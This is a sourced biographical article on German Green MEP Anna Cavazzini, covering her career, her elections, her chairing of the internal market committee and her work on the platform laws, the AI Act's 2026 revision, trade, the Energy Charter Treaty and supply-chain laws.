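# Anna Cavazzini: German Green MEP and chair of the European Parliament's internal market committee

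## Education, early career and election to Parliament

Anna Cavazzini (born 12 December 1982) is a German politician of Alliance 90/The Greens. She has been a member of the European Parliament since July 2019 and has chaired its Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO) since November 2020. The internal market is the set of common rules under which goods, services, people and money move between EU countries, so the committee's work ranges from product safety to online platforms. *Anna Cavazzini*, a profile by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, also lists her as a substitute member of the Committee on International Trade (INTA) and vice-chair of the Parliament's delegation for relations with Brazil. A substitute can speak and work on proposals in a committee but votes only when a full member of the same political group is absent.

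### How the Parliament makes law

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in groups based on political outlook, not country. The German Greens belong to the Greens/EFA group, an alliance of Green and regionalist parties. No group has ever held a majority of the seats, so every law needs votes from several groups. In *Bewerbung*, her application for a place on the Greens' list of European candidates, Cavazzini (2018) said she wanted the job partly because even a small group can therefore shape a great deal in the Parliament.

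Nearly all EU laws start as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' governments, then have to agree on one text. In the Parliament, the proposal first goes to a committee, which assigns it to a political group. That group names a rapporteur, the MEP who drafts the Parliament's position and later leads the negotiations on it. Each of the other groups can name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the draft on its behalf. Other committees with an interest in the subject may send an opinion, which proposes amendments and has its own rapporteur. The committee in charge can reject those amendments.

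Once the committee has voted, and unless the full Parliament objects, its negotiators enter trilogues, closed meetings where Parliament, Council and Commission settle the wording. The full Parliament and the Council must still vote on the agreed text, but its substance rarely changes by then.

The committee chair runs the committee's meetings and presides over the Parliament's team in trilogues, while the rapporteur leads on the content. A chair therefore attends negotiations on a very large number of laws that somebody else drafted. In a 2023 letter to the Greens in Saxony, Cavazzini wrote of pushing many laws "über die Ziellinie" (over the finishing line) in trilogues, and named platform regulation and product safety as examples. That is a fair description of a chair's work, and it does not claim that she wrote the laws.

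In *Bewerbung*, her application for a second term, Cavazzini (2023) told party delegates that she had led the negotiations on the EU's deforestation law "als Berichterstatterin im Binnenmarktausschuss" (as rapporteur in the internal market committee, IMCO). The title is correct but can mislead, because IMCO only gave an opinion on the law. The environment committee was in charge, and its rapporteur, the Luxembourg conservative Christophe Hansen, negotiated for the Parliament.

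### Education and first jobs

Cavazzini went to school in Schlüchtern, a small town in the west German state of Hesse. After her final exams she spent a year, 2002–03, as a volunteer with an environmental organisation in a mountain village in Mexico. She has come back to that year ever since when explaining her politics. In a short interview just after her first election, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Meet Anna Cavazzini* (2019), she said that the year "greatly politicized" her. She had seen poverty, the suppression of women, crime that went unpunished and serious environmental damage, all of it next door to the United States. She drew two conclusions, that the world was very unjust and that solidarity across borders could achieve something, and she gave them as her reason both for joining the Greens and for her choice of career. (The foundation is close to the party, and the interview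 was a friendly one.)

In 2003 she moved to Chemnitz, an industrial city in Saxony near the Czech border, for a bachelor's degree in European studies at the University of Technology. Ten countries, including Poland and the Czech Republic, were about to join the EU. In *BE01 Anna Cavazzini*, her 2018 application to the Saxon Greens, Cavazzini put this enlargement at the start of her political life and called the Green Youth in Chemnitz her political home. That account, written for delegates in Leipzig, focuses on Saxony and mentions a Mexican village only in a line of the CV. The version she gave a Brussels readership was about global justice, and very likely both are true.

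She finished the degree in 2006. From 2007 to 2009 she took a joint master's in international relations at the Free University and the Humboldt University in Berlin. At some point she also volunteered with an anti-nuclear group in India and lived for a time in the Czech Republic.

Cavazzini's first long job was at the European Parliament in Brussels, where she worked from September 2009 to June 2014 as an assistant to Ska Keller, a German Green then in her first term as an MEP who later became co-leader of the Greens/EFA group. Cavazzini covered trade and development. Assistants on such subjects read drafts, prepare amendments and deal with other offices and outside groups, so she had about five years' experience of parliamentary procedure before she became an MEP.

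In July 2014 she moved to the Federal Foreign Office in Berlin as a policy officer working on development finance. According to Progressive Governance's conference biography, *Anna Cavazzini*, she represented Germany in the negotiations at the UN Conference on Financing for Development in Addis Ababa in July 2015. Given her rank, she was presumably one of several people in the delegation.

From September 2015 to September 2016 she worked in New York in the cabinet, or private office, of Mogens Lykketoft, a former Danish foreign minister who was then president of the UN General Assembly. She worked on putting into practice the new Sustainable Development Goals, seventeen UN goals for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health and climate. Some biographies describe the year as a secondment from the German ministry, but her own CV lists it as a separate post.

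She then left government for the campaign group Campact, where she continued to work on trade policy from November 2016 to September 2017. Campact organises online petitions and demonstrations, and had helped to bring large crowds onto German streets against the EU's planned trade agreements with the United States and Canada. In October 2017 Cavazzini became human rights officer at Brot für die Welt ("Bread for the World"), the development agency of Germany's Protestant churches, and stayed until she entered Parliament.

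| Period | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2009 – June 2014 | Office of Ska Keller MEP, Brussels | Trade and development |
| July 2014 – Aug 2015 | Federal Foreign Office, Berlin | Development finance |
| Sept 2015 – Sept 2016 | Cabinet of the UN General Assembly's president, New York | Sustainable Development Goals |
| Nov 2016 – Sept 2017 | Campact, Berlin and Verden | Trade policy |
| Oct 2017 – June 2019 | Brot für die Welt, Berlin | Human rights |

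Almost everything in that table concerns relations between rich and poor countries, a subject she worked on at a parliament, a ministry, the UN, a protest organisation and a church agency in turn. The table includes no work on consumer law, which her present committee also covers, and no job in Saxony after her studies.

### Party offices

Alongside her paid jobs, Cavazzini held unpaid positions in the party. She sat on the Saxon board of the Green Youth in 2004–05 and on its federal board in 2005–06. From 2009 to 2014 she was a delegate to the European Green Party, the federation of Green parties across Europe.

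Her main office was that of spokesperson, from 2012 to 2019, of the Bundesarbeitsgemeinschaft Europa. The Greens keep a set of these federal working groups, in which members who know a subject prepare the party's positions on it, and this one deals with the EU. She shared the role. For the first year or so another of the group's spokespeople was Annalena Baerbock, the later German foreign minister, who dated her own time in the office to 2008–13 in Baerbock (2019), in *Bewerbung*. In 2013 Cavazzini headed the group that drafted the Greens' manifesto for the following year's European election. From 2016 to 2019 she also sat on the motions committee, which sorts and merges the hundreds of amendments that members send in before a party conference. It is unglamorous work, and good practice for a legislature. (The dates are those of her later CV. In 2018 Cavazzini gave 2011 as her start in the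 working group and 2014 as her start on the motions committee.)

Cavazzini's one reported attempt at national office was in January 2018, when the Greens met in Hanover to choose a new leadership. According to press reports, she stood for a place on the party's federal board and lost to Jamila Schäfer, a 24-year-old who had just finished a term as federal spokesperson of the Green Youth. The board has six full-time members, who have equal votes and their own staff. On the first day of the meeting, delegates changed the party's statutes so that the board's two "further members" became deputy chairs, as recorded in Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Umbenennung zwei weitere Mitglieder im Bundesvorstand in zwei stellvertretende Vorsitzende* (2018).

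Schäfer was deputy federal chair and European and international coordinator from 2018, according to her *Bewerbung* (Schäfer, 2019). Only press reports identify Cavazzini as the rival candidate, and Cavazzini mentioned the contest in neither of the applications she wrote later that year. If the reports are right, she lost the portfolio for which she was best qualified. Observers put both women on the party's left wing, so the delegates were probably not choosing between wings. Seven months after the contest, Cavazzini asked the Saxon Greens to back her for the European Parliament.

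### The elections of 2019 and 2024

Germany elects its 96 MEPs in a single nationwide constituency, with no minimum share of the vote needed to win seats and no way to favour individual candidates, according to the country sheet in IEU Monitoring's *European elections, 6* (2024). Voters choose a party, which receives seats in proportion to its votes and fills them from the top of its list down. Only the Christian Democrats (CDU and CSU) put up separate lists for the federal states (Länder).

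The official results for 2019 illustrate the difference. The Federal Returning Officer's *Alphabetical list of all elected candidates* shows the Christian Democrat Daniel Caspary as elected for the Land of Baden-Württemberg, and Cavazzini as elected from position 7 on the Greens' "List for all Länder". She often calls Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt her "Wahlkreise", or constituencies, and Bruegel and others have repeated the word, but legally she has no constituency. She looks after the two regions for her party, an arrangement that can change without a vote. In the 2019 interview with the Heinrich Böll Foundation, she mentioned only Saxony.

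For a Green candidate, the most important contest is for a good place on the list, which means persuading party delegates. Cavazzini started with the Saxon Greens, who met in Leipzig on 31 August and 1 September 2018. She told them she wanted Saxony to have its own Green MEP again, and promised to concentrate on two things. The first was a different kind of globalisation, with people and the environment ahead of corporate profit. The second was durable products and a right to repair, so that people would not need a new phone every two years. She wanted to pursue this in the internal market committee, which she came to chair two years later. She also promised to defend municipal services, above all water, against privatisation, and attacked the Saxon CDU for demanding border controls within the EU.

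The federal conference met in the same city from 9 to 11 November. The mood had darkened since late August, when far-right crowds marched through Chemnitz after a fatal stabbing and some attacked people they took for foreigners. Cavazzini mentioned Chemnitz, her "old home town", near the top of her application and said she would stand up for Green politics in places where it has little support. She had the backing of the Saxon party, the Thuringian party's board and the spokespeople of the federal working groups. Her programme was the same as before, but more detailed. It called for human rights protection along the whole supply chain, trade agreements that serve climate and labour standards, and an internal market in which competition no longer outranks social and ecological aims. The delegates gave her seventh place.

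In May 2019 the Greens won 20.5 percent of the German vote, their best result in any nationwide election, and 21 seats. Cavazzini was seventh on the party's list and would have been elected with well under half of those votes. She entered Parliament alongside Ska Keller, who headed the list and whose assistant she had been.

Four and a half years later, now an incumbent, she went through the same two steps. In her letter to the Saxon Greens, Cavazzini called herself a "Gesetzesnerd", a law nerd, who loves haggling over every paragraph. She promised to finish the laws on repair and on supply chains and to take on a large reform of EU customs rules, remarking that an MEP cannot deal only with the "sexy" subjects. She also wanted better rules against sudden border closures, which had hit Saxony hard during the pandemic. In her application to the federal conference in Karlsruhe in November 2023,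 she added two goals, a circular economy law to cut waste and the use of raw materials, and the EU's exit from the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investments in energy, including fossil fuels. She wrote much less than in 2018 about what is wrong with the world and much more about particular bills, and she no longer mentioned municipal water, which had been prominent in both earlier applications.

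She also emphasised her work in the east, such as school and company visits, repair cafés, collections of old mobile phones and an exhibition of photographs about forced labour. These letters asked for votes, so they are not independent evidence of how present she was. But the hostility she described there was real. In early May 2024 attackers in Dresden beat the Social Democratic MEP Matthias Ecke so badly that he needed surgery, and a Green campaign worker was hurt the same evening. "We will not be intimidated or displaced", Cavazzini said in Table.Media's *Anna Cavazzini* (2024).

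In the election on 9 June 2024, the Greens, by then part of an unpopular federal government, fell to 11.9 percent, and the far-right AfD came first across eastern Germany, the news service Nordot reported. The Greens fell from 21 seats to 12. Cavazzini had asked the Saxon Greens to help her get one of the top places on the party's list, and she was high enough on it to keep her seat. Few of her party's votes can have come from Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt, two small states where the Greens have always been weak. This does not count against her under the German system, but she owes her seat at least as much to voters in cities such as Hamburg or Freiburg as to those in Chemnitz.

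## Chairing the internal market committee: digital law, AI and her current offices

Cavazzini had been an MEP for less than sixteen months when she became chair of IMCO. Her predecessor, the Belgian Green Petra De Sutter, left Parliament in October 2020 to become a deputy prime minister of Belgium, and the post stayed with the Greens. The group chose Cavazzini as its candidate on 14 October, as Greens/EFA (2020) announced the same day. The committee elected her on 26 October. (Bruegel's profile dates her chairmanship from November, which is a few days late.)

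The committee re-elected her in January 2022 and July 2024. All three of her elections were by acclamation, without a ballot, according to IEU Monitoring and Agence Europe's *Anna Cavazzini elected Chair of European Parliament committee* and *Germany's Anna Cavazzini re-elected as chair of European Parliament's Committee*.

### How the groups share out the chairs

The political groups in effect decide who will chair a committee before it meets. After each European election, and again halfway through the five-year term, they divide the committee chairs among themselves using a formula called the d'Hondt method. The formula divides each group's number of seats by one, two, three and so on, and the groups choose committees in the order of the results, from highest to lowest. In July 2024 the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) had 188 seats and the Greens had 53, so the EPP could choose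 three committees (188, 94 and 62.7) before the Greens chose their first.

Each group then puts forward a candidate for the committees it has won, and the others normally accept the choice. Under Parliament's rules, a lone candidate needs no ballot unless enough committee members ask for one. Cavazzini's acclamations are therefore weak evidence of how conservatives or liberals rate her, though they do show that nobody objected strongly. Other groups can block a candidate, and in July 2024 they kept Patriots for Europe, a far-right group and the third largest in Parliament, out of every chair. IMCO's four vice-chairs, from the EPP, the Social Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew group, were also unopposed that month.

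### What a chair can and cannot do

A chair influences timing and tone by running the meetings and presiding over trilogues. Cavazzini can speed up a file, press negotiators to keep negotiating, or send a vice-chair to a trilogue in her place. She does not assign rapporteurships, which the groups' coordinators on the committee settle among themselves. She has one of the committee's 52 votes, and her group has four.

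She also signs documents for the committee, which can make her look like the author of laws that other people negotiated. After a trilogue, the committee in charge usually puts the agreed text to the plenary as a single amendment that replaces the Commission's proposal, and the chair signs it. On 16 April 2024 the committee submitted Amendment 86, which runs to 68 pages and contains the whole directive on repairing consumer goods. The first page of the European Parliament's *Common rules promoting the repair of goods* (2024) names Anna Cavazzini "on behalf of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection". The name of René Repasi, the German Social Democrat who steered the law through Parliament as rapporteur, appears a few lines further down.

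Cavazzini has more freedom when she speaks for the committee. When the Commission published a strategy for the single market in May 2025, Parliament's press service issued a statement from her as chair. She welcomed the plan and blamed most of the remaining barriers on member states that praise the single market "in their Sunday sermons" but apply EU law half-heartedly. She also backed an EU authority for market surveillance, the checks that keep unsafe goods off the market, and compared national inspectors dealing with online retailers to David facing Goliath. The committee does not vote on such statements, so they are better evidence of her own opinions than Amendment 86.

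Cavazzini declared 80 meetings with outside organisations between July 2024 and March 2026, 28 of them as chair, according to MP of the Week, a website that compiles Parliament's records. She met Apple in April 2025, a group of European online companies in June and OpenAI in July, under headings such as "digital policy". She also met Digitalcourage, a German privacy group, in November 2025 and the European consumer federation BEUC in January 2026. The entries show who met her, when and on what subject, but not what anyone asked for or how she replied.

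### Her priorities and the platform laws

As a candidate in October 2020, Cavazzini promised to involve civil society more and to make the committee "a place of lively public debate". Twelve days later, after the pandemic had led governments to close borders and had broken supply chains, she told the committee that her main concern was to keep the single market intact during the second wave, Agence Europe reported. In her statement on the day of her election, in Greens/EFA's *Anna Cavazzini elected new Chair of IMCO committee*, she tied the committee's work to the Green Deal, the EU's programme for cutting emissions and waste. She argued that high social, environmental and consumer standards would drive it forward, and that products would become safer and easier to repair. She also said the coming Digital Services Act had to benefit both Europeans and companies.

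By January 2022 she spoke less about the emergency. She said IMCO was at the heart of the "twin green and digital transitions" and named the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as two of the biggest files for regulating the digital single market. Laws on the circular economy and consumer protection, she said, would follow.

Between 2020 and 2025, her arguments changed much more than her aims. In a 2024 interview about the next five years, Agence Europe's *Anna Cavazzini says that EU "produced historic legislation"*, she linked consumer protection and the continuation of the Green Deal to the EU's competitiveness, a word she had not used in her 2020 and 2022 statements. Competitiveness had become the main theme of Brussels politics after an election that the right had won, and a Green chair who wanted to save environmental law had good reason to argue in those terms. In the 2025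 statement she also presented the single market itself as a form of simplification, because one rule replaces 27.

The two platform laws she named in 2022 were the largest digital laws to pass through the committee in her first term as chair. The Commission proposed both in December 2020, less than two months after her election.

The Digital Services Act deals with what online platforms carry. Platforms must let users report illegal content, explain why they remove something and offer a way to complain. Those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the dangers their services create, for example to children or elections. The Commission can fine these companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. The Digital Markets Act deals with the market power of "gatekeepers", companies such as Apple and Google that control access to customers. Among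 other things, it forbids them to rank their own products above those of rivals. Fines can reach 10 percent of turnover, or 20 percent for repeated breaches.

Cavazzini's role in both laws was as committee chair, and she did not lead the negotiations on either. The Danish Social Democrat Christel Schaldemose was rapporteur for the Digital Services Act, and the German Christian Democrat Andreas Schwab was rapporteur for the Digital Markets Act. Alexandra Geese negotiated the Digital Services Act for the Greens, according to Greens/EFA.

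Cavazzini's published verdict on the laws is favourable but short. She called the legislation of the whole 2019–24 term "historic". The sharpest criticism comes from the United States, whose government regards the Digital Services Act as a tool for censoring American companies and their users. In December 2025 it barred five Europeans from entering the country on those grounds, including the two heads of HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse. Cavazzini met HateAid as committee chair in February 2026 and declared the subject as "US sanctions". Supporters of the law reply that it leaves the definition of illegal content to existing national and EU law, and that it gives users a new right to appeal when a platform removes their posts. This answers the criticism well on illegal content, but less well on the duty to reduce "risks", which also covers lawful speech and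 leaves the Commission a good deal of discretion.

### The AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The act imposes stricter duties on more dangerous uses and bans a few practices, such as social scoring by governments and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. "High-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants or decide who gets a public benefit, must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most other systems face light transparency duties or none. Parliament and Council later added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

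Cavazzini made her case for the AI law in a 2021 debate with Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, IEU Monitoring reported. She argued that goods and services could no longer move freely if every country wrote its own AI rules, so the EU needed one rulebook. It also had to guarantee that AI systems were safe and respected fundamental rights. She saw "enormous potential" in AI for the climate, healthcare and saving scarce resources, but wanted human oversight and tough enforcement because a system that discriminated could have disastrous consequences for people's lives.

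Little of this was specific to the Greens. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal who chaired Parliament's special committee on AI, also spoke of protecting citizens and strengthening the digital single market. He put more weight than Cavazzini on start-ups and removing unnecessary burdens, and less on enforcement. The broad agreement helps explain the later majorities. It also postponed the argument over how much the law should cost companies, which came back in 2025.

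IMCO and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) handled the act jointly, with one rapporteur each: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO and Tudorache for LIBE. They reached a deal with the Council in December 2023 after 36 hours of negotiations. On 13 February 2024 the two committees approved it by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Cavazzini called this an "overwhelming majority", and it was more than four in five of the votes cast. *A new decisive step for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Baccini, 2024), an account of the day, includes comments on the negotiations from both rapporteurs, but only the remark on the result from Cavazzini. No provision of the act is known to come from an amendment of hers. It is safest to say that she co-presided over the committees' work on a law she supported.

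### The 2026 revision

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to start in stages, with most of those for high-risk systems due on 2 August 2026. By late 2025 preparations were badly behind. Many member states had not designated enforcement authorities, and the technical standards companies would use to comply were unfinished, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing by Parliament's research service (Niestadt, 2026). On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws.

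KI Bundesverband (2025), the German association of AI companies, found several of its long-standing demands in the draft, including a later start for the high-risk duties and less registration and paperwork. Its managing director, Daniel Abbou, called the draft a "Lichtblick" (a ray of hope). According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also welcomed the delay but wanted further changes. It asked the EU to raise the threshold of computing power above which the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". It also objected to the act's copyright rules, which apply beyond the EU's borders.

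The critics objected that people would stay unprotected for longer. One of those quoted by Euronews warned that a biased AI model could lead to someone being refused a loan, or that an insurer could raise someone's premiums based on predicted health, without the person ever knowing. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, pointed out that the high-risk rules are not retroactive. A system already on the market when they start generally falls under them only if its developer later changes its design significantly. Each month of delay therefore increases the number of systems that may never have to comply, and companies have a reason to release their products before the deadline.

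There was still a strong case for some delay, since a company can hardly prove that it meets a standard that doesn't exist yet. But the missing standards justify only a later date, not exemptions for whole groups of products. The negotiations nearly failed over those exemptions.

IMCO and LIBE again worked together, now with Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, as co-rapporteurs. In March 2026 the committees adopted their position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the duties to when the standards were ready. The MEPs preferred fixed dates so that companies could plan. They chose 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as employment, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products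 that already have their own safety laws. They also added a ban on "nudifier" programs, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. On 26 March the full Parliament backed the position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

At the end of April, talks with the Council broke off after twelve hours over how far to exempt products with their own safety laws, such as machinery, from the AI Act. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Greens' negotiator in IMCO, Kim van Sparrentak, accused the EPP of a "coup" with the far right to benefit "a handful of German companies". Markéta Gregorová, who negotiated for the group in LIBE, said the EPP had put exemptions for companies above the protection of women and children. Neither of them criticised the delay itself, but Van Sparrentak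 complained that the new dates might now come too late, which would leave companies in a legal vacuum in August.

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The agreement kept Parliament's two dates, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In June, Parliament gave final approval to a text that included the ban on nudifiers and a clause to stop the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules from overlapping, Colombo writes in *High-risk AI systems*. The Council approved it on 29 June. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the rest of the act kept its starting date of 2 August 2026, so the revision changed the timetable much more than the duties.

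It is not clear whether Cavazzini supported or opposed the delay. Parliament's announcement of the committee vote gives the totals and quotes both co-rapporteurs, but not the chair. Van Sparrentak and Gregorová spoke for the Greens, and a chair would be unlikely to contradict her own group's negotiators in public, but their statements do not establish her view. Nor does what she said in 2021, since someone who wants tough enforcement could have voted against the delay, to protect people sooner, or for it, because inspectors cannot enforce much without standards.

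### Her offices in December 2026

Besides chairing IMCO, Cavazzini is still a substitute member of INTA and vice-chair of the Brazil delegation. The European Parliament's *Declarations Anna CAVAZZINI* lists her conflict-of-interest statements for the committee chair role, dated July 2024, and for the delegation role, dated September 2024.

The chair is the most visible of her three roles, but she does most of her own negotiating outside the internal market committee (IMCO). MP of the Week lists nine files on which she had been shadow rapporteur in the current term by June 2026. Six were reports in the trade committee, one of them shared with foreign affairs, and two were opinions for other committees. Only one, on public procurement, was an IMCO report. None of the nine was about AI or online platforms.

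She co-led the German Greens' delegation in the Parliament during the 2019–24 term, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation, but does not lead it now. In an older Greens/EFA list, Rasmus Andresen is the only German head of delegation, so she may have shared the post for just part of that term. After the 2024 election the delegation chose the migration specialist Erik Marquardt as its leader, Knigge reports in *Erik Marquardt ist Gruppenchef der Grünen*.

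Her current two-and-a-half-year term as chair ends in January 2027, when Parliament redistributes its offices. Bas Eickhout, the Dutch co-president of her group, Greens/EFA, announced in May 2026 that he was leaving Parliament, saying he no longer had the energy to continue after the mid-term elections, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch co-chair of Greens/EFA group, Bas Eickhout, leaves European Parliament* (2026). In October the group presented Terry Reintke and the Romanian Nicolae Ștefănuță as its new co-presidents. For Cavazzini to stay on as chair, the Greens would have to secure IMCO again when the groups divide the chairs, and then nominate her for a fourth time. In 2020 they named her only twelve days before the committee voted.

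## Trade, supply chains and forests

Trade was the subject Cavazzini knew best when she entered Parliament, and her position on it has changed little since. She thinks access to the EU market should depend on labour, human rights and environmental standards, and that trade agreements should protect workers more and investors less. She does not reject trade agreements as such. In her 2023 letter to the Greens in Saxony, she wrote that these agreements should be "wirklich gut fürs Klima" (really good for the climate) and stop contributing to deregulation, deforestation and "Sozialdumping" (competition through low wages and poor working conditions).

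Parliament can do little to achieve this through the agreements, because the Commission negotiates them and Parliament can only accept or reject the result. But it can amend laws on what companies may sell in Europe, wherever the goods come from. Much of what Cavazzini wanted from trade policy has therefore ended up in product and company law.

| File | Her role | Vote in Parliament | State in December 2026 |
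|---|---|---|---|
| Investment policy report | Rapporteur for INTA | Adopted June 2022 | Not binding |
| Exit from the Energy Charter Treaty | Co-rapporteur, for INTA | 560 to 43 (April 2024) | EU left in June 2025 |
| Deforestation Regulation | Rapporteur for IMCO's opinion | 552 to 44 (April 2023) | Two delays, first duties due on 30 December 2026 |
| Forced-labour ban | Chair of one of the two committees in charge | 555 to 6 (April 2024) | Applies from December 2027 |
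| Due diligence directive | Supporter, not rapporteur | 374 to 235 (April 2024) | Much narrower, applies from July 2029 |

### Investors and the Energy Charter Treaty

Cavazzini's report on the future of EU investment policy dealt with the treaties that governments sign to protect foreign investors. EU member states have well over a thousand. These treaties typically promise investors fair treatment and compensation for expropriation, and many let investors enforce these promises through arbitration. Parliament adopted the report, taking the position that the EU and its members should no longer sign or ratify treaties with this kind of arbitration. It also wanted to stop fossil-fuel investors from using the Energy Charter Treaty against climate policy.

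That treaty dates from 1994. It was meant to protect energy investments in unstable, formerly communist states, Nordot reported, but it also covers investments in western Europe. If a government decides to end coal power by 2030, for example, a foreign company that owns a coal power station there can challenge the decision. The company must first seek a settlement, but after three months without one it can go to arbitration without trying the country's courts. Normally the company and the government each pick one arbitrator, and the two sides or an outside body choose the third.

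The arbitrators then decide whether the government has broken the treaty. They can order the state to pay damages, which may include profits the power station would have made in later years, but they cannot strike down the coal law. Neither side can appeal the substance of the decision, and courts in most countries will enforce the award. Only investors can bring such a case, and people living next to the power station have no similar right against its owner.

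Cavazzini objects mainly to this special route. Table.Media's *EU withdrawal from Energy Charter clears penultimate hurdle* (2024) quotes her as saying after the 2024 vote that fossil investors could no longer attack climate policy by "bypassing ordinary courts". Fossil-fuel companies had used the treaty to demand billions of euros from taxpayers, according to The Guardian's *MEPs vote to leave treaty used by investors to sue* (2024). The German company RWE, for example, claimed about €1.4 billion from the Netherlands over the country's coal exit, but later dropped the case.

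Defenders of the treaty argue that energy investments take decades to pay off, and that a government can change the rules after the money is spent. An investor who doubts the local courts will then demand a higher return or stay away. The treaty has also protected some of the investment that the Greens want. Spain has faced about fifty claims, mostly from investors in solar and wind power after it cut their subsidies. The defenders' argument is strong for countries with weak courts but much weaker inside the EU, where the Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that investors from one member state cannot use the treaty's arbitration against another.

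Cavazzini had a brief official role in the EU's withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty. The European Parliament's *Recommendation on the draft Council decision on the withdrawal of the Union* (2024) names her and Marc Botenga, a Belgian MEP from the Left group, as rapporteurs for the trade and industry committees. They took on the file on 21 March 2024, according to the tracking site Parltrack, and their draft was ready on 2 April. The committees backed it a week later by 58 votes to 8, and the full Parliament gave its consent on 24 April, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs consent to the EU withdrawing from the Energy Charter Treaty*. Parliament could only approve or reject the withdrawal, not amend the text.

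The governments had already done the hard bargaining. The Commission proposed leaving the Energy Charter Treaty in July 2023, but some member states wanted to stay in a modernised version. By the time of the vote, nine others had announced they were leaving, including Germany, France, Spain and Poland, according to Dupré's *The European Parliament votes in favor of the EU's withdrawal* (2024). The governments compromised: the EU would leave, but individual members could remain. The Commission told MEPs that the Council should adopt the withdrawal and the modernisation together, according to Agence Europe's *Overwhelming support in European Parliament for withdrawal from Energy Charter Treaty*.

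Her remark after the vote was therefore overstated. Investors can still sue members that stay in the treaty, and a "sunset clause" protects existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves. The EU holds that the clause does not apply between its own members, but a Swiss or Japanese investor can still rely on it.

In her November 2023 application to the federal party, Cavazzini wrote that Parliament had decided "auf meine Initiative hin" (on my initiative) that the EU should leave the treaty. She did not become rapporteur for the exit until four months later, so she must have meant Parliament's resolution of 24 November 2022, which called for a coordinated withdrawal. Her investment report had prepared the ground for it five months earlier. But the resolution was a joint text of several political groups, and it came just after several governments had announced their own exits.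 She was one of its promoters, but the record does not show that Parliament acted on her initiative.

### The deforestation law and Brazil

As vice-chair of Parliament's Brazil delegation, Cavazzini has visited Indigenous communities in the Amazon. In the same application she wrote that their forest had been replaced by soya for European animal feed, and that products linked to deforestation had no place in the EU. The delegation has no power over legislation, but it maintains contact with Brazilian politicians and gives her a reason to follow particular disputes. In November 2024 she met Brazilian and European groups to discuss Grão-Pará Maranhão, a planned port and railway in north-eastern Brazil, according to her declarations on MP of the Week.

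Cavazzini drafted the internal market committee's opinion on the Deforestation Regulation, which covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, and many products made from them. Companies may sell these goods in the EU only if they do not come from land deforested after 31 December 2020 and their production complied with the laws of the country of origin. To show this, importers must file a statement with the coordinates of the plots where the goods were produced.

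Exporting countries, including Brazil, object that the EU is replacing their rules with its own. Brazilian law generally allows a landowner in the Amazon forest to clear up to a fifth of a property, so soya grown on that land can be legal in Brazil but barred from sale in the EU. Supporters of the regulation reply that the EU is only deciding what it buys, and that if it required only that products be legal where they were produced, a government could open the EU market to products from any deforestation it chose to permit.

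That answers the complaint about sovereignty well, but it does not help small farmers. A large soya producer can easily supply coordinates, but a cocoa trader in West Africa may depend on thousands of smallholders who have never mapped their land. The easiest way for a European company to cut its risk is to buy from someone else.

The law was due to apply from 30 December 2024. That October, after complaints from companies and trading partners, the Commission proposed a twelve-month delay. The EPP then won a vote in Parliament, with support from the far right, to add a category of "no-risk" countries with far lighter duties. The Council rejected the new category, and only the delay became law. Three weeks after the Commission's proposal, Cavazzini met Greenpeace, WWF and three other environmental organisations as committee chair to discuss the regulation.

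In autumn 2025 the Commission warned that its computer system could not handle the expected number of statements. Parliament approved a second delay on 17 December by 405 votes to 242, with Greens/EFA voting against. Large and medium-sized companies now have until 30 December 2026, and most smaller ones until 30 June 2027. The change also removed printed goods such as books from the law, and now only the company that first puts a product on the EU market has to file a full statement. This answers a fair complaint about several companies filing statements on the same goods. The delays are harder to defend, because they penalise companies that had spent money to be ready on time.

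### Forced labour and due diligence

In its last full week before the 2024 election, Parliament passed two laws that make similar demands on human rights. One bans from the EU market any product made with forced labour at any stage, whatever the size of the company. The Commission investigates suspected cases outside the EU, and national authorities investigate those inside it. If they find forced labour, the company must withdraw the product, and customs officers can stop further shipments.

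The authorities generally have to prove that forced labour was used. That is difficult where a government organises the forced labour and keeps inspectors out, as in China's Xinjiang region. Parliament had wanted companies dealing in goods from high-risk areas to prove that no forced labour was involved, but it dropped this demand in the negotiations. Businesses had a serious argument against it, since a company can rarely prove that something did not happen several suppliers away. The final law does let the authorities decide on the facts they have when a company or government refuses to cooperate.

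In her 2023 letter to the Saxon Greens, Cavazzini wrote that the Commission had proposed this ban on her initiative. This is harder to confirm than her claim about the energy treaty. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the ban in September 2021, nine months before Parliament called for one, and the proposal followed in September 2022. Cavazzini was one of many MEPs and campaigners who wanted a ban, and their pressure probably helped, but nothing in these events suggests that the proposal began with her. The rapporteurs were Maria-Manuel Leitão-Marques, a Portuguese Social Democrat, and Samira Rafaela, a Dutch liberal.

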